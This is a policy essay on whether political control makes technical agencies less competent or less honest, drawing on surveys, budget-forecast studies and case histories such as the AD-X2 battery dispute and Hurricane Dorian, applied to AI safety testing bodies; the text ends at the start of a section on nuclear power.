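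PART also measured something narrower than scientific independence. A testing center with clear goals, sound accounts and enough finished evaluations could still have scored well if its director suppressed every embarrassing report. The scores are therefore evidence about whether political leadership makes a unit less competent, and only indirectly about whether it makes the unit less honest.

Lewis also found that programs whose bureau chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher, about twice the gap between programs run by career officials and those run by appointees. However, only 7% of the programs had such chiefs, and Congress may have given fixed terms mainly to bureaus that were already well run or widely supported. Giving the US center's director a fixed term might help, but probably by less than 11 to 12 points.

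Programs created when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency scored about 4 points lower, which fits Moe's argument that opponents bargain for rules that weaken an agency. Any law passed in 2027 to protect the US center would come from a similarly divided government.

### Agencies with more than one purpose

After the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, commentators blamed regulators that had other duties, such as promoting the industry they supervised. Governments responded by reorganizing these regulators, including the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2017) challenged the diagnosis.

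Carrigan also used PART. According to a Cato Institute review of his book, he matched each federal program to its agency and compared three groups: regulators with several purposes, more traditional regulators, and agencies that don't regulate. The reviewer pointed out that an agency could score well by efficiently enforcing rules that raise prices or protect established companies. Carrigan studied how well agencies performed their tasks, whatever the merits of those tasks.

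His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), examined a broad set of federal agencies and confirmed part of the conventional wisdom, that agencies with more programs performed worse. The main reason appeared to be that they more often had to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies. For example, an agency that inspects farms and also promotes their products has to both police and help the same farmers. Running a museum alongside the inspections might distract the agency, but it wouldn't create that conflict.

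In Lewis's study, each additional graded program in a bureau was associated with a total score about half a point lower, so a bureau with six programs would score about 3 points less than a bureau with one. This rough estimate was borderline significant at best, and the study counted programs whether or not they conflicted.

By Carrigan's reasoning, the number of duties an AI safety body has matters less than whether they concern the same companies. The US center's combination of duties is the harmful kind, because it serves as industry's main contact in government and also evaluates that industry's products. A metrology laboratory that tests AI models and calibrates scales has many duties, but they seldom conflict.

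Even so, separation isn't always the right remedy, because it can create new problems. When one agency has both duties, its head can settle disputes between the staff responsible for each and require them to share what they know. After a split, the two agencies have to negotiate, and each can pursue its own goal without caring about the other's. The conflict remains, but a minister or president with less time and knowledge has to resolve it. For example, if a government took testing away from the office that deals with AI companies, the testers might lose early news of upcoming models. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan also spoke of the need to resist the urge to reorganize an agency after a disaster.

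The PART scores ended in 2008, before the oil spill and Fukushima, so they can't show whether the reorganizations after those disasters improved anything. Using the scores also means comparing agencies that had several duties with agencies that didn't, and these probably differ in other ways too. An old agency, for example, may have accumulated both duties and problems over decades.

### Ministries and agencies in Norway

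Regulators also differ in their relationship with the politicians above them, which *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) calls vertical structure. Norway has unusually good data on this. Its ministries work directly under ministers, while its agencies are formally separate, though a minister is normally still politically responsible for them.

Egeberg and Trondal (2009), in *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy*, compared ministry and agency officials using surveys from 1986, 1996 and 2006. The surveys went to all ministry officials of a certain grade, which usually required a university degree, and to a random third of their counterparts in agencies. They excluded officials with less than a year in office. Response rates ranged from 59% to 72%, and 1,874 ministry officials and 1,452 agency officials responded in 2006. Respondents rated how important various considerations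 were in their work. The table gives the percentage who called each one very or fairly important.

| Workplace and year | Political leaders' signals | Professional concerns | Wishes of users and clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, 1986 | 90 | 90 | 67 |
| Ministry, 1996 | 89 | 91 | 58 |
| Ministry, 2006 | 89 | 95 | 67 |
| Agency, 1986 | 53 | 92 | 80 |
| Agency, 1996 | 58 | 93 | 71 |
| Agency, 2006 | 67 | 94 | 77 |

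Agency officials paid less attention to politicians than ministry officials did, even when Egeberg and Trondal compared officials with similar work. Among those who spent much of their time on laws and regulations in 2006, 96% in ministries and 76% in agencies considered political signals important. Among senior officials, the figures were 94% and 73%. In a regression that included tasks, rank and the amount of public debate about the subject, whether an official worked in a ministry or an agency had about twice as strong an effect as either tasks or rank.

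Public debate had a slightly stronger effect on the importance officials gave to political signals than whether they worked in an agency or a ministry. In 2006, 77% of agency officials working on much-debated subjects considered these signals important, almost the same as the 80% of ministry officials working on less-debated ones. AI safety is now much debated, so making a testing body an agency would probably protect it less from political influence than the same change would protect a mapping office.

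Professional considerations mattered equally inside and outside ministries, which is encouraging for bodies like UK AISI that sit inside them. But nearly everyone said these considerations were important, and officials can sincerely value both expertise and political loyalty when the two don't conflict. The answers therefore can't show which officials would defend professional considerations against a minister.

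Agency officials also paid more attention to users and clients than to politicians. An AI safety body's clients would include AI companies. A body further from ministers could therefore end up closer to the industry, especially if it depended on companies to grant access voluntarily.

Ministries could recover some of their influence by having their own staff work on the same subjects as an agency. In 2006, 72% of agency officials who reported such an overlap considered political signals important, compared with 47% of the others. Similarly, White House offices in Washington took up subjects that the US center was already working on. But the officials themselves reported the overlap, and those who often heard from the ministry were probably more likely to know about it.

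Physical distance seems to matter much less. *Agencification and Location* (Egeberg and Trondal, 2010) used a survey of Norwegian agency officials and found that an agency's geographic location had little effect on its autonomy or influence. A government that wanted independent testers would gain little by moving them to another city if the chain of command stayed the same.

### Do different people choose different workplaces?

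Egeberg and Trondal attribute the difference between ministries and agencies to limited attention. Officials cannot consider everything, so they concentrate on the problems their organization expects them to notice. But the difference may also arise because people who enjoy politics prefer to work in ministries, while people who prefer technical work apply to agencies.

This kind of self-selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose there are two types of official. The political type always considers ministers' signals important, and the technical type does so half the time, wherever they work. If 78% of ministry officials and 34% of agency officials are the political type, then 89% of officials in ministries and 67% in agencies will call political signals important. These are the 2006 figures, even though the workplace has no effect on anyone in this example.

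The explanation is probably a mixture. Controlling for tasks and rank rules out some alternatives but doesn't show what officials were like before they took the job. To find that out, researchers would need to follow the same people as they changed jobs, or survey an agency's staff before and after a ministry absorbed it.

For a government choosing where to put its testers, whether a workplace changes people or attracts different ones matters mostly in the short run. If the workplace changes people, moving a unit into a ministry should soon affect its current staff. If self-selection explains the difference, the same scientists would at first behave much as before, and the unit would change as some left and different people applied. UK AISI continued to publish after its move to the Cabinet Office, which is consistent with the slower process but also with the move having made no difference.

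### Optimism in budget forecasts

PART scores depend on examiners' judgments, and surveys depend on what officials are willing to say. A budget forecast, by contrast, is a technical result that anyone can later compare with what happened. Honest forecasters also make mistakes, sometimes large ones, but their errors should roughly cancel out over many years and countries. If the errors consistently lean in the direction governments would like, something other than ordinary uncertainty may be the cause.

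Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries and found that they leaned toward optimism. A chart based on his data, de Rugy's *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, gives the average error in forecasts of the budget balance:

| How far ahead | Average over-optimism, as a share of GDP |
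|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% |
| Two years | 0.8% |
| Three years | 1.5% |

In a country with an annual output of €1 trillion, the three-year error would amount to €15 billion.

The average alone doesn't prove that politicians influenced the forecasts. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of the data come from 1999 to 2011. This period includes a financial crisis that private economists also largely failed to predict, and one shared surprise can make forecasts in many countries look too optimistic. Frankel found that the bias was larger during booms, but that could also be an honest mistake, because people often expect good times to last.

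The euro countries provide a better test because they had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. A government above this limit had a special reason to want a forecast of a falling deficit. In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, Frankel and Schreger (2012) compared countries with different budget rules and institutions. In the version published in 2013, they reported that governments above the limit systematically forecast rapid improvements that didn't happen.

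For example, a government with a deficit of 4% might expect it to fall to 3.5% in three years. If its forecast contained the average three-year bias, it would announce a deficit of 2%. The forecast would then satisfy the rule without any spending cuts or tax increases. Some governments may have sincerely planned cuts that they later failed to make, so not every false forecast was necessarily deliberate. But it is hard to explain why forecasters would understand the economy less well just above 3%.

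The bias was smaller where an independent fiscal institution, a body protected from government control, produced the forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found this effect for forecasts made while a country was above the limit, when political pressure would have been strongest. Outside Europe, Frankel pointed to Chile, which in 2000 began having independent expert panels estimate the long-run trends behind its budget. Its official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms.

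This is the closest available measure of politics changing a technical result, and it supports independence. But countries choose whether to create such institutions, and a government that already wanted honest figures would be more willing to give up control of them. The apparent benefit of independence could therefore come from the government's existing attitude rather than from the new institution.

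American studies of forecasting, which Lewis summarizes, are less favorable to complete separation. Among state governments, the most accurate forecasts came from agencies that mixed political and career control, with either an appointed director and career staff or a career director and staff who could be dismissed at will. At the federal level, OMB was more optimistic than the less politicized Social Security Administration in some of its longer-range forecasts, but its optimism didn't vary with how politicized OMB itself was.

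Forecasters can please a government without falsifying anything, by choosing a slightly higher growth rate from a range of defensible ones, which shrinks the projected deficit. AI testers have similar choices, such as how many attempts to give a model, how much computing power to use and how hard to try to get around its safeguards. A tester who stops early may honestly report that the model failed, even though another day's work would have shown that it could succeed.

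*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* concludes that the EU's budget rules made over-optimism worse. The rules penalized governments for bad figures, which gave them a reason to forecast better ones. Attaching legal consequences to AI tests could create a similar problem. If a law banned the release of models above some level of capability, a government that wanted a particular model released would have a new reason to influence the test. The law would need to protect testers from that influence as well as set the threshold.

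### What American scientists reported in 2018

*Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey that asked federal scientists about political interference. In February and March 2018, the Union of Concerned Scientists (an advocacy group) and Iowa State University sent the survey to 63,248 email addresses at 16 federal agencies and received 4,211 responses, a rate of 6.67%. Response rates at individual agencies ranged from 2.17% to 19.12%.

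The published analysis focuses on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), three Interior Department agencies combined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table shows the percentage of respondents who agreed with each statement or, in the second row, chose it from a list.

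| Statement | EPA | Interior | CDC | NOAA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to political interests hinders science-based decisions | 83 | 58 | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Political appointees are among the greatest barriers to such decisions | 60 | 40 | 21 | 17 | 10 |
| Money or staff time has moved away from politically contentious work | 65 | 57 | 47 | 28 | 20 |
| The agency follows its scientific integrity policy | 46 | 76 | 87 | 79 | 80 |

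All these scientists worked under the same president, but their experiences apparently differed a great deal. Even the CDC and FDA, which both belonged to the Department of Health and Human Services, differed by 16 percentage points on the first question. NOAA is the closest comparison for the US center because both are in the Commerce Department. Its scientists reported less interference than those at the EPA or Interior, but 42% is still worrying. NIST was not among the 16 agencies.

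Subject matter may explain some of the differences. The EPA writes environmental rules that the administration wanted to loosen, while much of the FDA's work was less controversial. Leadership probably mattered too, since several FDA scientists volunteered praise for their commissioner's grasp of science. Studies of expert leaders test this idea more directly.

Respondents seldom blamed their immediate managers. At each of the five agencies, between 64% and 74% said that their direct supervisor consistently supported scientists who took defensible positions that might be politically contentious. The EPA's figure, 65%, was slightly higher than the CDC's. The EPA's scientists were therefore unhappy mainly with people further up the chain of command. This may also explain why so many respondents complained about interference yet thought their agency followed its integrity policy. Goldman and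 colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of their fellow scientists, and that such policies deal more with scientists' conduct than with appointees'.

At the EPA, 31% of responding scientists said they had avoided working on climate change or using the phrase, although nobody had explicitly told them to. The figure was 26% at Interior, 16% at NOAA and 5% at the CDC. Reviewing only written orders would not have revealed this avoidance.

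Earlier surveys show that such perceptions can change while an agency stays where it is. In 2015, 24% of EPA respondents disagreed that they could openly express concerns about the agency's work without fear of retaliation. By 2018, this had risen to 44%. At the FDA, the share fell from 36% in 2006 to 22% in 2018.

### How much a low response rate matters

Goldman and colleagues warn that their respondents don't represent federal scientists in general. People who were angry at the administration or sympathized with the Union of Concerned Scientists may have been more likely to answer. Others may have been too frightened to answer, and officials told some staff at the EPA, NOAA and the Fish and Wildlife Service not to take part. The EPA's mailing list also lacked job titles, so many of those who didn't respond may not have been scientists.

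If half the respondents in a survey with a response rate of 6.67% agree with a statement, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 3% to 97%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. The extremes are very unlikely, but the survey can't exclude them. The Norwegian surveys are much better, but the most extreme assumptions about the missing officials would still allow a range of about 60% to 93% for attention to political signals in ministries in 2006, and 40% to 81% in agencies.

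The differences between American agencies are more believable than the percentages, because some of the bias probably affected every agency. But the comparison would also be biased if fear kept more people from responding at the EPA than at the FDA, or if anger led more of them to respond. The survey is good evidence that hundreds of scientists perceived interference in 2018, but weak evidence of how common interference was.

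### From large agencies to small teams

The studies agree that politics affects technical agencies, though its influence is usually partial. Programs run by appointees scored a few points lower, and most Norwegian agency officials still paid attention to ministers. They also agree that incentives can matter a great deal even when the structure stays the same, as forecasts above the euro deficit limit and the EPA's changing answers suggest. The best evidence for formal protection comes from fixed terms and independent fiscal institutions, but in both cases the governments that granted the protection may have been unusual to begin with.

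AI safety bodies are far smaller than the agencies in these studies. Among the bureaus for which Lewis had employment data, those under career officials averaged about 8,200 employees, and those under Senate-confirmed appointees about 17,900. UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, and most other AI safety bodies have much smaller budgets than UK AISI. Lewis advised caution in applying his results to smaller, less well-known programs because these were more likely to be missing from his data.

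Small size probably makes the effects of leadership less predictable. The head of a bureau with 10,000 employees can't read every report, and several layers of managers might soften or delay a political instruction. The director of a team of 40 can read everything and knows who wrote it, so a good director can protect the whole team and a bad one can damage it within weeks. Among units of this size, the differences may therefore be much larger, in either direction, than the average gap of 5 or 6 points in Lewis's study.

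AI safety bodies are also too young for their directors to have the long experience in the organization that seemed to help career officials, unless governments promote people who joined in 2023 or 2024. AI testing is a young profession too. Budget forecasters have conventions that make a strange assumption easy to spot, while AI testers still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities. A minister could therefore defend a preference for a convenient method as taking one side in a scientific debate.

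On the other hand, AI testers have good offers elsewhere, so they may resign rather than accept interference. The Norwegian officials and the respondents to the 2018 survey were people who had stayed. Surveys of current staff will miss much of the harm if the most independent scientists have already left.

Better statistics won't solve this problem soon. PART scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so researchers would need about 170 programs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.5 points. Fewer than 340 AI safety bodies exist, and there will probably never be that many.

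Research on forecasts could offer a way to study political influence on AI safety bodies. Before a model's release, a testing body could record how likely it thought particular kinds of misuse were, and give the estimates to an auditor if publishing them would be dangerous. A few years later, outsiders could check whether its errors tended to be in the direction its government preferred. Two hundred such estimates from one body would be better evidence about political influence than a survey of its staff.

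## Case histories: technical agencies under pressure from their own departments

Surveys and program scores suggest that politics affects technical agencies, but they rarely show who gave an order or how the scientists responded. Four well-documented disputes provide some of that detail. In each, the agency's own political leaders put pressure on its work, but its place in government did not change. Two took place in the Commerce Department, and the oldest involved the laboratory that later became NIST.

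### The battery additive AD-X2

In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling a powder called AD-X2 that he said could revive dead car batteries. A lead-acid battery produces current by turning the material on its plates into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the reaction. If the battery is left discharged for long, the sulfate grows into large crystals that are hard to convert back. Ritchie claimed his powder prevented or cured this.

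The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, found that the battery additive AD-X2 was essentially a mixture of magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt). The bureau had seen this mixture many times. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's official history of the affair, the bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped.

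To stay out of commercial disputes, the bureau had a policy of testing products mainly for other agencies and advising the public on types of product without naming brands. But this let Ritchie claim that the bureau had condemned AD-X2 without testing it. In 1950 the bureau made an exception and allowed the National Better Business Bureau, a business group that opposed false advertising, to announce that government tests of AD-X2 had found no benefit. Ritchie organized his distributors, and 28 senators wrote to the bureau in the second half of 1951.

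Allen Astin, a physicist who had just taken over as director, tried to settle the matter with a public test in 1952, using a procedure that Ritchie had proposed and the bureau had modified. The bureau treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and couldn't tell which were which.

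The untreated batteries were essential because Ritchie's instructions could revive many weak batteries without any powder. They told customers to clean the battery posts, top up the liquid and charge slowly. Astin later told the Senate that if the bureau had treated every battery, it would have had the same experience as Ritchie's satisfied customers.

Ritchie rejected the result anyway. He and the bureau had disagreed about when to replace acid with water during charging. Astin thought they had reached a compromise a few days before the test, but nobody had written it down, and Ritchie called the change "ruinous".

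In December 1952, staff of the Senate's small business committee publicized tests from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that seemed to contradict the bureau. MIT had used very dilute acid, found only in nearly flat batteries, and drew no conclusion about AD-X2's commercial value. The bureau checked eight of MIT's findings and could confirm only that treated batteries formed smaller bubbles while charging, which made no practical difference to a car.

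### The Commerce Secretary fires the director

The Post Office stopped Ritchie's mail on grounds of fraud on February 24, 1953, a month after Dwight Eisenhower became president. The new Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, was a businessman who had promised a better climate for business, and a company on whose board he sat had used AD-X2 and liked it. Three days later, the Post Office suspended its order at the request of Weeks and a senator.

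The department then moved against the bureau's publications. On March 4 Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the bureau, ordered it to stop giving out information on battery additives. By NIST's account, the department's publications chief told the bureau to burn all copies of its main circular on the subject, but they settled for locking the copies away. The head of the bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case it disappeared. In April the department began requiring advance approval for new publication projects. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), a full account of the tests, bears the words "administratively restricted" and a stamp approving it for public release in October 2015.

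On March 24 Sheaffer asked Astin to resign. For weeks, Astin had tried and failed to see Weeks. Weeks also never replied to Astin's written proposal that the National Academy of Sciences and the bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists, help set up reviews of the bureau and its battery tests.

Weeks told the Senate on March 31 that the bureau wasn't objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". He seemed to want customers' opinions to count for more than a controlled experiment. His better argument was that an error by a government laboratory could ruin a small company that couldn't afford experts to challenge it. That was a good reason to order the independent review that Astin had suggested, but it didn't justify dismissing him before the review had been done.

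### How Astin kept his job

Martin's *Acid Test* says dozens of scientific organizations censured the firing. As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to quit. Many of its scientists worked on weapons, and the head of that work warned that losing them could set back the country's guided missile program. Their weapons work therefore gave the scientists leverage unrelated to batteries.

Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to examine the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on at least temporarily. Weeks gave in on April 17, one day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect.

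Martin (2025), a historian of science, found that the Visiting Committee, which came to defend Astin, had doubted whether he was right for the job and had considered using the dispute to replace him. The committee changed its mind when it saw the political stakes.

The Senate hearings in June went less well for the bureau's science. The committee's chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking how so many experienced businessmen could be wrong about a product they bought repeatedly. Astin explained why results meant little without untreated batteries for comparison, but he didn't convince the skeptics. They came to like him, though, and Thye told Astin he would be glad to have him as a friend.

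Weeks reinstated Astin in August, but the Academy's committee on the battery tests didn't issue its report until the end of October, so its published findings can't have saved him. The committee called the bureau's work "excellent" and found the evidence adequate to support the bureau's view that AD-X2 had no merit. The Visiting Committee had unanimously urged Weeks to keep Astin, and a separate committee reviewing the whole bureau had been advising Weeks privately. Martin calls the result a political and institutional victory, because the scientists had defended their authority without persuading the government that they were right about the powder.

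Ritchie also won. The Post Office canceled its fraud order that August, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint against him in 1956, after one of its examiners decided that customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence. The bureau kept its director and its reputation, but AD-X2 stayed on the market despite the bureau's finding.

### What changed between the bureau and the department

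Weeks moved the bureau out of Sheaffer's control and put it under James Worthy, an assistant secretary who had opposed the firing. Sheaffer resigned in September. Weeks became a strong supporter of the bureau, and Astin remained director until 1969.

The committee that reviewed the whole bureau, led by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, prompted larger changes. Scientific and engineering societies began appointing panels to inspect each of the bureau's units every year, and four weapons divisions with 2,000 employees moved to the Army and Navy. The transfer let the bureau concentrate on measurement, but it also removed the staff whose threat to leave had probably worried the government most.

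To keep the scientists out of political disputes, the Kelly committee also recommended that the Commerce Secretary and the bureau's director divide responsibility for policy on commercial product tests. The bureau eventually gave up these tests altogether. The present US center could hardly do the same, since its main job is assessing companies' models.

No new law protected the bureau, and the president could still remove its director at will. The physicist Gaylord Harnwell had argued in June 1953 that it should become an independent agency if its place in the Commerce Department exposed it to commercial pressure, but the bureau stayed in the department. Its later freedom depended a lot on department officials remembering what had happened the last time a secretary fired a director.

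### Hurricane Dorian

On September 1, 2019, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit harder than anticipated. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham then received questions from the public and tweeted that Alabama would "NOT see any impacts". The Weather Service is part of NOAA, the Commerce Department's ocean and weather agency.

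The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) gives the fullest account of what followed. It found no evidence that the forecasters knew about the president's tweet. But on the evening of September 5, Trump's acting chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the forecasters appeared to have contradicted the president intentionally, and that Trump wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both".

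Ross was traveling in Greece and passed the job to his own chief of staff, who began texting NOAA's leaders at about 1 a.m. Washington time. Later that morning NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Roberts, met department officials at Commerce headquarters. They had come to prepare a timeline, but the task changed to writing a public statement, and most participants couldn't or wouldn't tell investigators who had decided this. A department lawyer typed the statement on his iPad and saved no earlier drafts.

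NOAA released the unsigned statement that afternoon. It criticized the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that didn't match the forecast probabilities. The criticism was technically defensible, because the September 1 forecast had given a small part of Alabama a 5–10% chance of tropical-storm-force winds. But Jacobs himself told investigators that it was "splitting hairs", and nobody needed a correction to a five-day-old forecast. He and several NOAA employees said they had objected to the sentence about Birmingham, but most of the department's officials didn't remember any objection.

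NOAA's career staff publicly defended the forecasters. Craig McLean, who led the agency's research, praised them in a memo on NOAA's website. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the agency would investigate the statement.

That investigation relied on NOAA's scientific integrity policy. Many American agencies have such policies, which typically forbid officials to suppress or distort scientific findings and give staff a way to complain. NOAA hired an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration, to investigate, and in 2020 the academy's panel found that Jacobs and Roberts had violated the policy. SpacePolicyOnline's *Commerce IG Slams Department Officials for Sharpiegate, Congress Wants Answers* pointed out that this inquiry was narrower than the inspector general's, covering only two NOAA officials. The people who had asked for the statement worked at the department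 and the White House.

The inspector general, who could investigate the department itself, concluded that it had led a flawed process that discounted NOAA's participation and had required a statement that didn't serve NOAA's interests. She warned that the statement's rebuke could make forecasters more hesitant to issue safety messages. Her office did not judge the statement's scientific accuracy.

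According to Government Executive's *IG* (2020), she then complained that the department had "delayed, thwarted and effectively estopped" the release of her full report, which the department denied. WSLS (2020) reported that senators from both parties told Ross to make his staff cooperate. The full report came out on July 9, ten days after she had planned to post it.

Jacobs kept his post. Trump later nominated him again, and the Senate confirmed him as head of NOAA in October 2025. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered agencies to restore the scientific integrity policies they had before Joe Biden's presidency and to put senior appointees in charge of handling alleged violations. Such policies are unlikely to protect scientists from political appointees if other appointees enforce them.

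### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, estimates each month how many jobs the American economy has gained or lost. It publishes before all the surveyed employers have replied, so it revises the figures over the next two months. On August 1, 2025, it reported a gain of just 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000.

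Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. He accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence, as Reuters reporter Lucia Mutikani noted. McEntarfer, an economist, had worked at the Census Bureau and the Treasury, and the Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8, a vote Fortune (2025) described as bipartisan. The commissioner has a four-year term, but the law allows the president to end it early, so the term did not protect her.

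Trump then chose E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Antoni had often criticized the bureau, and Trump said Antoni would ensure that the numbers were "HONEST and ACCURATE", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2025). Economists across the political spectrum objected, according to Fox Business' *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September.

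The next nominee, Brett Matsumoto, was much more conventional. He had joined the bureau as an economist in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 in a single vote on dozens of nominees, so the margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*, he took office on August 11, 2026. By then the bureau had gone a year without a permanent head.

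There is no public sign that anyone altered the employment figures. An Associated Press story in Newsday reported in early 2026 that the bureau had revised its July 2025 estimate only slightly, from 73,000 to 72,000. A director who wanted better numbers would have had to get them past many employees who follow published methods. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose any meddling. She thought lost public trust and withheld resources might do more harm in the long run.

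The bureau did become weaker. HR Brew (2026) reported that it had recently lost nearly a quarter of its staff and now published state figures on job openings and turnover once a year instead of monthly. A long government shutdown also stopped most of its work in October and November 2025. The bureau's funding had fallen by more than 22% between 2010 and 2025, so these problems weren't all retaliation for the July report. But a government can get rid of a statistic it dislikes by not funding the survey, which is much harder to recognize as interference than firing a commissioner.

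### The EPA's chemical assessments

The EPA created its Integrated Risk Information System, IRIS, in 1985. IRIS scientists review the research on a chemical, decide what harm it can cause and estimate how much people can safely take in. Suppose the highest dose that causes no harm in animals is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The scientists might divide this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The safe dose would then be 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. If someone persuaded them to drop one of these factors, the safe dose would be ten times as high, even though the experimental results were the same.

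IRIS was in the EPA's Office of Research and Development, which did not write regulations. The offices responsible for air, water and chemicals could use IRIS estimates when writing theirs. An office that has to negotiate with companies or defend a rule in court has a reason to prefer estimates that make those tasks easier. A shared source also helps offices avoid using conflicting numbers for the same chemical. In 1983 the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* urged agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but opposed moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies altogether.

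Separation had drawbacks. IRIS was slow, and chemical companies complained that its estimates were too cautious. It completed the first full draft of its formaldehyde assessment in 2010 but didn't finish the assessment until August 2024, partly because the National Academies criticized the draft and partly because the first Trump administration stopped the work.

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would eliminate its Office of Research and Development. It had already begun moving scientists into the offices that regulate chemicals, air and water, and it planned a smaller science office under the agency's administrator. The EPA argued that the reorganization would save money and connect research more closely to its legal duties. The reorganization also removed the barrier between those who estimate a chemical's danger and those who must decide whether to restrict it.

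That October, ProPublica reported that IRIS scientists had finished an assessment of PFNA, a long-lasting "forever chemical", in April, but the EPA had not released it. The reorganization didn't retract older IRIS assessments. But companies will produce new chemicals and researchers will find new evidence about old ones, so assessments lose value if nobody independent updates them.

### What protected the findings

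| Case | How leaders applied pressure | Main defense | What happened to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-X2, 1953 | Publication ban; forced resignation | Scientific societies; threatened resignations; outside review | Reviewers upheld them, but the product stayed on sale |
| Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | White House request through the Commerce Secretary | Public forecasts; career staff; inspector general | The forecast stood, but NOAA rebuked its authors |
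| Labor statistics, 2025 | Dismissal of the commissioner | Published methods; release schedule; economists' objections | No known changes, but fewer reports |
| EPA chemical assessments, 2025 | Elimination of the research office | Earlier peer review and published assessments | Older assessments remained, but a finished one went unreleased |

Published methods helped outsiders check a finding but didn't stop leaders from attacking it. The National Academy could evaluate the battery tests because the bureau had kept careful records and used proper controls. Anyone could look up the Dorian forecasts, but the department also took from them the small probability it used to justify its rebuke.

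Outside review came late in both Commerce cases. It cleared Astin's scientists months after his dismissal, and the inspector general reported almost ten months after the Dorian statement. In 1953, Bronk's refusal to start a review without Astin had more immediate effect than the review itself. The refusal worked because Weeks wanted the Academy's approval, and a secretary who didn't care about that approval could have ignored it.

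Professional allies were most useful when they could create problems for the government. Weapons scientists could threaten to leave, which could have delayed a missile program, and economists could make it embarrassing for senators to confirm Antoni. IRIS also had many scientific supporters, but a well-organized industry opposed it, and its scientists had no similar leverage.

Fixed release schedules were probably the labor statistics' best protection. Investors, journalists and the Federal Reserve expect the jobs report on a known date, so they would notice immediately if an official held it back. IRIS assessments take years and often miss their planned dates, so outsiders can't easily tell a political delay from an ordinary one.

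Despite these defenses, Astin and McEntarfer both lost their jobs, and only Astin got his back. Both were removed before anyone had examined the accusations against them, because no law required an examination first.

### The cases that nobody remembers

These disputes are famous because somebody resisted or because an official acted in public. Cases in which an agency gave in quietly are much harder to find. One occurred at the National Bureau of Standards a few years before AD-X2, over a waterproof paint called Aquella. After two magazines praised the paint and misreported the bureau's tests, its director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter of correction, and the bureau sent copies to more than 20,000 people who asked about the product. Would-be distributors complained through the governor of Georgia. In 1946 Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace retracted the letter, and the bureau stopped sending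 it.

No one campaigned publicly for Condon's letter. The bureau replaced it with a summary of the test results, so the data remained available, but readers lost the director's plain statement that Aquella was no better than other products.

The famous cases could make agencies seem better at resisting political pressure than they are. Suppose political leaders put pressure on 20 agencies. Fifteen comply quietly, five fight publicly, and four of those five win. A historian who knew only about the public fights would conclude that agencies resist successfully 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Some agency heads may also refuse in private and see the minister drop the matter, but officials who refused have more reason to talk about it later than those who gave in.

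Even a complete list of such cases would leave out scientists who avoided a subject before anyone asked them to. In the 2018 survey, many EPA scientists said they had done this.

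## Case histories: agencies that were separated from their departments

The Commerce Department kept the National Bureau of Standards after the AD-X2 affair. In four other cases, governments took safety work away from people who also had to promote an industry or defend a department. The US National Transportation Safety Board left its department completely, but the offshore drilling regulator only became a separate bureau under the same cabinet secretary.

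### Nuclear power

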